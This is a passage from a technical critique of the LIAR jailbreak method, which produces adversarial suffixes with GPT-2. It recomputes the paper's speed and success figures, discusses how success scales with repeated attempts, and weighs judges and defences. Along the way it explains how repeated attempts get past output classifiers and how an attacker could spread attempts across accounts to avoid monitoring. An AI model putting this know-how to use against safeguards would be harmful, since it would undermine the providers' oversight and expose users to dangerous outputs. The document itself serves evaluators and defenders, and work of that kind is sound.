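More randomness is not always better. Making GPT-2 nearly deterministic raised ASR@1 from 12.19% to 18.59% but lowered ASR@100 from 95.19% to 84.62%. Making it much more random than normal lowered ASR@1 to 5.77% and ASR@100 to 66.35%. The suffixes have to differ from one another and still read as plausible continuations of the request.

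### The speed claim

The paper compares speed by dividing the total time of an attack by its success rate:

$$\text{Time/ASR}=\frac{\text{setup time}+104\times k\times\text{time per suffix}}{\text{ASR@}k}.$$

GCG needs 1 minute of setup and 15 minutes per suffix, which gives $(1+104\times 15)/86.37$, or 18.07 minutes per percentage point. The paper reports 10.21 minutes for LIAR, but that figure contains a unit error. At 0.078 seconds each, the 10,400 suffixes take 811 seconds, and the paper can reach 10.21 only by counting those seconds as minutes. The correct value is about 0.18 minutes, so the error made LIAR look far slower than it is. The same error affects the figure for AdvPrompter, which the paper bases on 10 attempts. With the error corrected, AdvPrompter is more efficient at 100 attempts than at 10.

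A larger omission makes LIAR look faster than it is, because the formula counts the time to write suffixes but not the time the target takes to answer them. The paper's figure of 45 seconds for 100 attempts on one request also leaves out the answers, since it consists of 37 seconds of setup and 8 seconds of writing suffixes. Elsewhere, Beetham and colleagues report that Vicuna-7B takes 0.192 seconds to write a 32-token reply and 1.569 seconds to write a 150-token one. Replies to 100 suffixes would therefore add about 19 seconds at 32 tokens each, which is close to the length used in the experiments, or 157 seconds at 150 tokens each, the length used in earlier work.

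The next table applies both corrections. Its first column comes from the paper, and the other columns are recalculations that use Vicuna-7B's reply times for all six targets.

| Attack | Minutes per percentage point, as published | Units corrected | With 32-token replies | With 150-token replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 18.07 | 18.07 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AutoDAN | 18.02 | 18.02 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
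| AdvPrompter | 19.81 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 18.5 |
| LIAR | 10.21 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 3.6 |

LIAR comes out about 100 times as fast as GCG if replies take no time, 30 times as fast if they are short, and 5 times as fast if they are long. The abstract's claim of "10 to 100x faster" therefore holds for the short replies used in the experiments but not for long ones. An attacker who stops at the first success would need less time on easy targets, because many requests succeed within ten attempts.

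LIAR rarely succeeds early on Llama 2, so stopping at the first success saves little time. With 150-token replies, LIAR takes about 74 minutes per percentage point there and GCG about 66, so LIAR loses its speed advantage on the most resistant of the six targets. Time per percentage point also doesn't show that LIAR falls short of GCG's 23.7% success rate on Llama 2 even with 1,000 attempts.

### A hundred attempts against one

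In their main comparison, Beetham and colleagues set LIAR's ASR@100 against the ASR@1 of GCG and AutoDAN. They defend this by pointing to LIAR's speed. LIAR can generate over 10,000 suffixes before GCG finishes its first. If the target model also has to answer each one, the number drops to about 3,300 with short replies and 550 with long ones, which is still well over the 100 attempts LIAR is given.

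Counting only GCG's final reply greatly understates the computation it uses, because that one attempt comes after a long search on the target model itself. In the configuration that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used, GCG takes 250 steps and tests 512 candidate suffixes at each, or 128,000 in all.

The comparison allows GCG only one reply, although generating more would take almost no extra computation. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which an earlier study compared the best of 392 replies from its own attack with a single GCG reply and concluded that its attack was more effective. They call this "apples-to-oranges" and propose trying 392 of the suffixes produced during a 500-step GCG run on the target. Because these suffixes all come from one run, GCG would not have to start from scratch for every new attempt.

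Doing so takes little extra computation. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one GCG step takes about 92 times as much computation as sampling a 256-token reply, so a hundred extra replies would add the equivalent of roughly one step to a run of hundreds. The same paper found that, for a fixed amount of computation, shifting effort from search to sampling more than doubled the harm such attacks elicited. GCG's 23.7% success rate on Llama 2 is for one reply, and its rate for 100 would probably be higher.

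The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that wraps it in science fiction, both on Vicuna-7B. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for the fiction attack, but it was allowed up to 25 replies while the fiction attack was allowed one. When both were allowed at most five, the fiction attack reached 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The second test also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

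Whether LIAR's comparison with GCG is fair depends on which resource is limited. For a tester who has the model's weights but limited computing time, comparing 100 quick LIAR attempts with one slow GCG attempt is reasonable, provided GCG may also sample more than once. For someone defending a public chatbot, the number of requests matters more, and LIAR needs 100 times as many as a finished GCG suffix.

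AdvPrompter is the only rival that the paper tests at equal numbers of attempts. With one attempt, LIAR is behind on all six targets. With 100, it nearly matches AdvPrompter on Vicuna-7B and Mistral and matches it on Falcon and Pythia, but it is still 15 points behind on Vicuna-13B and 25 behind on Llama 2. AdvPrompter's larger prompter does not explain its lead, because the Llama 2 base model, without AdvPrompter's training, did no better than GPT-2 as a prompter against Vicuna-7B. The lead must come from training, which helps most on resistant targets. On Llama 2, AdvPrompter reached a 7.7% success rate in ten attempts, while LIAR needed between 100 and 1,000 to do as well.

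## Testing and defending a model against repeated attempts

An evaluator testing a model against LIAR or a similar attack has to choose the requests, a baseline, the number of attempts and a judge. Any of these choices can change the success rate by tens of percentage points. Defenders need the same measurements to tell whether a safeguard stops an attack or only slows it.

### Requests and baseline

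The number of requests limits the precision of the result. With 104 requests, as in LIAR's main experiments, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. AdvBench also contains near-duplicate requests, which add less information than distinct ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used a 50-request subset that excludes them.

The mix of requests also affects how safe a model appears. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight open-weight models 264 requests, divided evenly among 11 kinds of harm. Without any attack, the models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of the requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those for sexual content. A test with a larger share of requests for sexual content would make the same models look less safe.

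A baseline of plain repeats is fair only if it uses the same number of attempts, sampling settings, reply length, judge and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) as the attack. When Beetham and colleagues changed Vicuna-7B's system prompt, the success rate of 100 plain repeats on MaliciousInstruct fell from 43% to 24%.

The attempts must also differ from one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of their own tests had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with random sampling switched off, so the 100 attempts were in effect only one. Each reply looked normal on its own. They now count the distinct replies to each request, take the median over all requests and divide by N. With sampling switched on, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

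A low ratio is a reason to look closer, but it can have a harmless cause, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A high ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rules out exact copies but not many rewordings of one idea.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

LIAR's ASR@1 on Vicuna-7B is 12.55%. If every attempt on every request had that chance, ten attempts would succeed on

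$$1-(1-0.1255)^{10}\approx 73.8\%$$

of requests. The measured figure is 53.08%, because requests differ in difficulty. Extra attempts are wasted on a request that has already given way, and do little for one that almost never does. On Llama 2 the gap is far wider. An equal chance of 0.65% per attempt would give 47.9% after 100 attempts, but LIAR reached 3.85%.

SABER, the method proposed in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, models these differences. It treats each request's chance of success as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The evaluator makes $n$ attempts on every request, counts the successes and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. For large $N$, the share of requests that survive all attempts is then approximately

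$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts divides the surviving share by the same number. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so the share falls slowly. (One passage in the SABER paper has this the wrong way round.)

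In practice, SABER usually starts from the measured result at $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, about $20\%\times 0.1^{0.3}$, or 10%, should still survive.

SABER predicted ASR@1000 more accurately than the obvious alternative in tests with two target models, two judges and three attacks, none of which was LIAR. The alternative takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break, however long the attacker continues. With 100 attempts per request, it missed the true ASR@1000 by 12.04 points on average, compared with 1.66 for SABER.

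The formula can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate, which is useful for anyone setting a limit on attempts. In three test cases, SABER used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to reach 95% success. It predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithms of the requests' chances of success roughly follow a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the surviving share falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate. Biroli fitted this model to 100 variants of each of 400 AdvBench requests and predicted the results of 10,000 attempts on two small Qwen models. The predicted surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 on one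 Qwen model and 1.9 on the other for a Beta fit.

Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the target's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access. A smaller check used random letter changes. The model should apply to any attack that draws its variants independently, as LIAR does, but Biroli did not test suffixes.

LIAR's own results depart from a power law in the direction Biroli predicts. On Vicuna-13B, ten attempts failed for 68.65% of requests, and 100 attempts failed for 20.19%. A power law fitted to those two points predicts 5.9% after 1,000 attempts, but the measured share was 0.96%. On Llama 2, the same calculation predicts an ASR@1000 of 5.4%, but the measured value was 9.29%. SABER's predictions were also too low in nine of its 12 test cases.

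None of this is conclusive, because the last Vicuna-13B figure rests on a single surviving request, and Biroli shows that the curve for any finite test set behaves oddly near the end, where it depends entirely on the one or two hardest requests. Still, a defender who extends a power law far beyond the measured attempts should expect the forecast to be too optimistic.

### The judge

LIAR's keyword judge checks only about 30 tokens of each reply. When Beetham and colleagues increased the length of Vicuna-7B's replies from 32 to 150 tokens, ASR@100 fell from 96.15% to 87.50%, a difference of nine requests. They explain that a longer reply has more chances to include a refusal phrase.

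Chance probably accounts for part of the drop. ASR@100 was lower with 10 tokens (93.27%) than with 32, but cutting a reply short can never add a refusal phrase, so the runs must have used fresh replies for each length. Something else also changed between experiments, because ASR@1 at the standard length was 7.80% here and 12.55% in the main results. That gap is much too large to be due to chance over about 10,000 replies, and the paper doesn't explain it.

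The main weakness of a keyword judge is that it never checks whether the reply helps with the request, even when it reads more of the reply. The paper's appendix includes a short remark that answers nothing, which Beetham and colleagues label a false positive. They also count a set of instructions as a success, though they describe its contents as incorrect. Drift causes a similar error, because the judge records a success even when the suffix has changed the request.

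An evaluator can reduce the effect of drift by having the judge compare the reply with the original request and ignore the suffix. Maple and colleagues apply this principle to disguised requests. Their judge also scores separately whether the reply treats harmful conduct as acceptable and whether it gives usable help with it, so a disclaimer does not lower the score for usable instructions.

The stricter judge in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* follows StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme from 2024:

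$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so ratings of 3 on both scales are not enough. For 100 plain repeats on Llama 2, a keyword judge recorded 100% success, a trained classifier 80%, and this judge 50%.

An attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu scored 96.0% with the keyword judge and 2.7% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English. The trained classifier's scores did not always fall between those of the other two judges. It rejected every reply to a science-fiction attack that scored 37.3% with the StrongREJECT-style judge.

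Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's false alarms, because a single false alarm is enough to count a request as broken. Biroli had two automated judges label the same replies and checked a sample by hand. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier from IBM, flagged 4.4% of replies, but only 14% of those were harmful. The classifier released with HarmBench flagged 0.3%, of which 79% were harmful. If the false alarms were spread evenly across requests, 100 attempts per request would produce at least one false alarm on about 98% of requests with Granite Guardian and 6% with the HarmBench classifier.

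A hand check can be small. ASR@100 on 104 requests depends on whether each request has at least one real success, so a person can read the flagged replies to each request until they find one. Checking a sample of unflagged replies would also show what the judge misses. In Biroli's audit, 3% of the replies that neither judge flagged were harmful.

### What to report

The most useful record is the number of successes and attempts for each request, from which anyone can work out the success rate at smaller budgets. If a request succeeded $H$ times in $G$ attempts, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them contains a success is

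$$1-\binom{G-H}{N}\bigg/\binom{G}{N}.$$

For example, two successes in 100 attempts give a 19% chance of success within ten. This estimate only works if the tester continues after the first success. An attacker would stop there, but a tester who stops loses information about how easy the request was.

If every attempt at a request fails, it is accurate to report "no success in 100 attempts" but not to call the result "safe". When each attempt has a 3% chance of success, all 100 will still fail about 5% of the time, so this result cannot rule out a per-attempt chance of nearly 3%.

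Along with the counts, a report should give the plain-repeat baseline, the judge's error rates, the reply length and the sampling settings. It should also distinguish 100 suffixes with one reply each from ten suffixes with ten replies each. In Biroli's model, the two are nearly equivalent while the number of replies per prompt is small, but further replies to the same prompt eventually help the attacker less than new prompts do.

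### Reminders and perplexity filters

Beetham and colleagues tested LIAR against only one defence, a reminder that wraps the request and its suffix in an added instruction to answer safely.

| Target | ASR@100, no defence | ASR@100, with reminder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.12% | 59.62% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.81% | 32.69% |

That is a large effect for a sentence or two of text, though the attack still succeeds on 62 of the 104 requests on the smaller model. Beetham and colleagues report only ASR@100, so it is unclear whether the reminder stopped the attack on the other requests or only delayed it. They also don't report how often the reminder made the model refuse harmless questions.

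The evidence against perplexity filters is weaker than it looks, because Beetham and colleagues never ran one on LIAR's prompts. They report an average perplexity of 2.13 for LIAR's suffixes and 94,619 for GCG's, and describe this as a direct evaluation of robustness to perplexity-based defences. They also do not name the model that scored the suffixes. Their formula uses the symbol that elsewhere stands for the target model, which suggests that each target did the scoring. The only scorer they name, the chat version of Llama 2 7B, was used in a separate comparison involving prompts with scrambled letters.

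The perplexities reported for LIAR are also implausibly low. In one experiment, Beetham and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature to 10, so it chose almost evenly among 50 candidates for each token. No scoring model can predict such choices well, so the average perplexity should be far above 10, yet they report 2.96. Either the calculation is wrong or the numbers are on a different scale from the paper's formula. The ratio between LIAR's perplexity and GCG's is therefore unreliable.

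The underlying point is probably still correct, because GPT-2's ordinary continuations are fluent and GCG's suffixes are not. A proper test would set the filter's threshold to let through, say, 99% of ordinary users' messages, then measure LIAR's ASR@100 with the filter running.

### Classifiers, limits and monitoring

Classifiers can check the user's message before the model answers, or the reply before the user sees it. LIAR looks poorly suited to evading an input classifier, since every prompt contains the harmful request word for word. An output classifier can ignore the suffix and judge what the model wrote. Beetham and colleagues tested neither kind of classifier, so these expectations are based only on the attack's design.

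Repeated attempts can also get past a classifier. Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time and an output classifier catches 95% of those replies, with independent misses. The chance that at least one harmful reply gets through in 100 attempts is about 5%, compared with 63% without the classifier, but it rises to 39% over 1,000 attempts. If the classifier always catches replies to a particular request, repeating that request won't help the attacker. Testers therefore need to measure the whole system over many attempts, because multiplying average error rates can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

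Stricter classifiers block more legitimate work. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking, and that its classifiers will still block some harmless uses. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This describes the worst known failure, so it can't be converted into a success rate after a given number of attempts.

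Limiting the number of attempts exploits LIAR's main weakness, its need for many queries. Beetham and colleagues' results suggest that allowing an attacker ten attempts per request instead of 100 would cut the success rate from 97% to 53% on Vicuna-7B and from 80% to 31% on Vicuna-13B. The limit would make almost no difference on Falcon-7B, where ten attempts already succeed on 99% of requests.

Account monitoring could enforce such a cap more selectively than a general rate limit. A hundred LIAR prompts for one request share the same opening and mostly end in refusals, a pattern few ordinary users produce. A provider could slow or review an account after several refusals of nearly identical requests. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, so the provider would also need to compare requests across accounts.

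Caps on attempts help less against attacks that succeed early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks that revise their prompts over several steps succeeded mostly in the first few steps, with diminishing returns afterwards.

### Results on newer models

Resistance to persistent attackers can also be expressed as a cost. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood their attacks. A cost figure can include accounts, computing time and skilled labour, which ASR@k leaves out, but it also depends on the testers' skill.

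*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and tested them on ten models with a single judge. The results are a reason to test with more than one attack. Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded only 9.13% of the time on average, but one succeeded 82% of the time. On GPT-5.1, attacks that draw many candidates succeeded 50.9% of the time on average, compared with 26.8% for attacks that learn from the target's replies. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, at 45.0% and 71.5%. Each attack used its default budget, so these comparisons are not at equal numbers of attempts.

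LIAR is not among those 30 attacks. Maple and colleagues tested more recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and found that attacks raised the average rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, possibly because they detected the style of a jailbreak. The benchmark does not measure repeated attempts. Maple and colleagues keep its list of attacks secret so that developers cannot train for the test, which means outsiders cannot tell whether LIAR is on the list.
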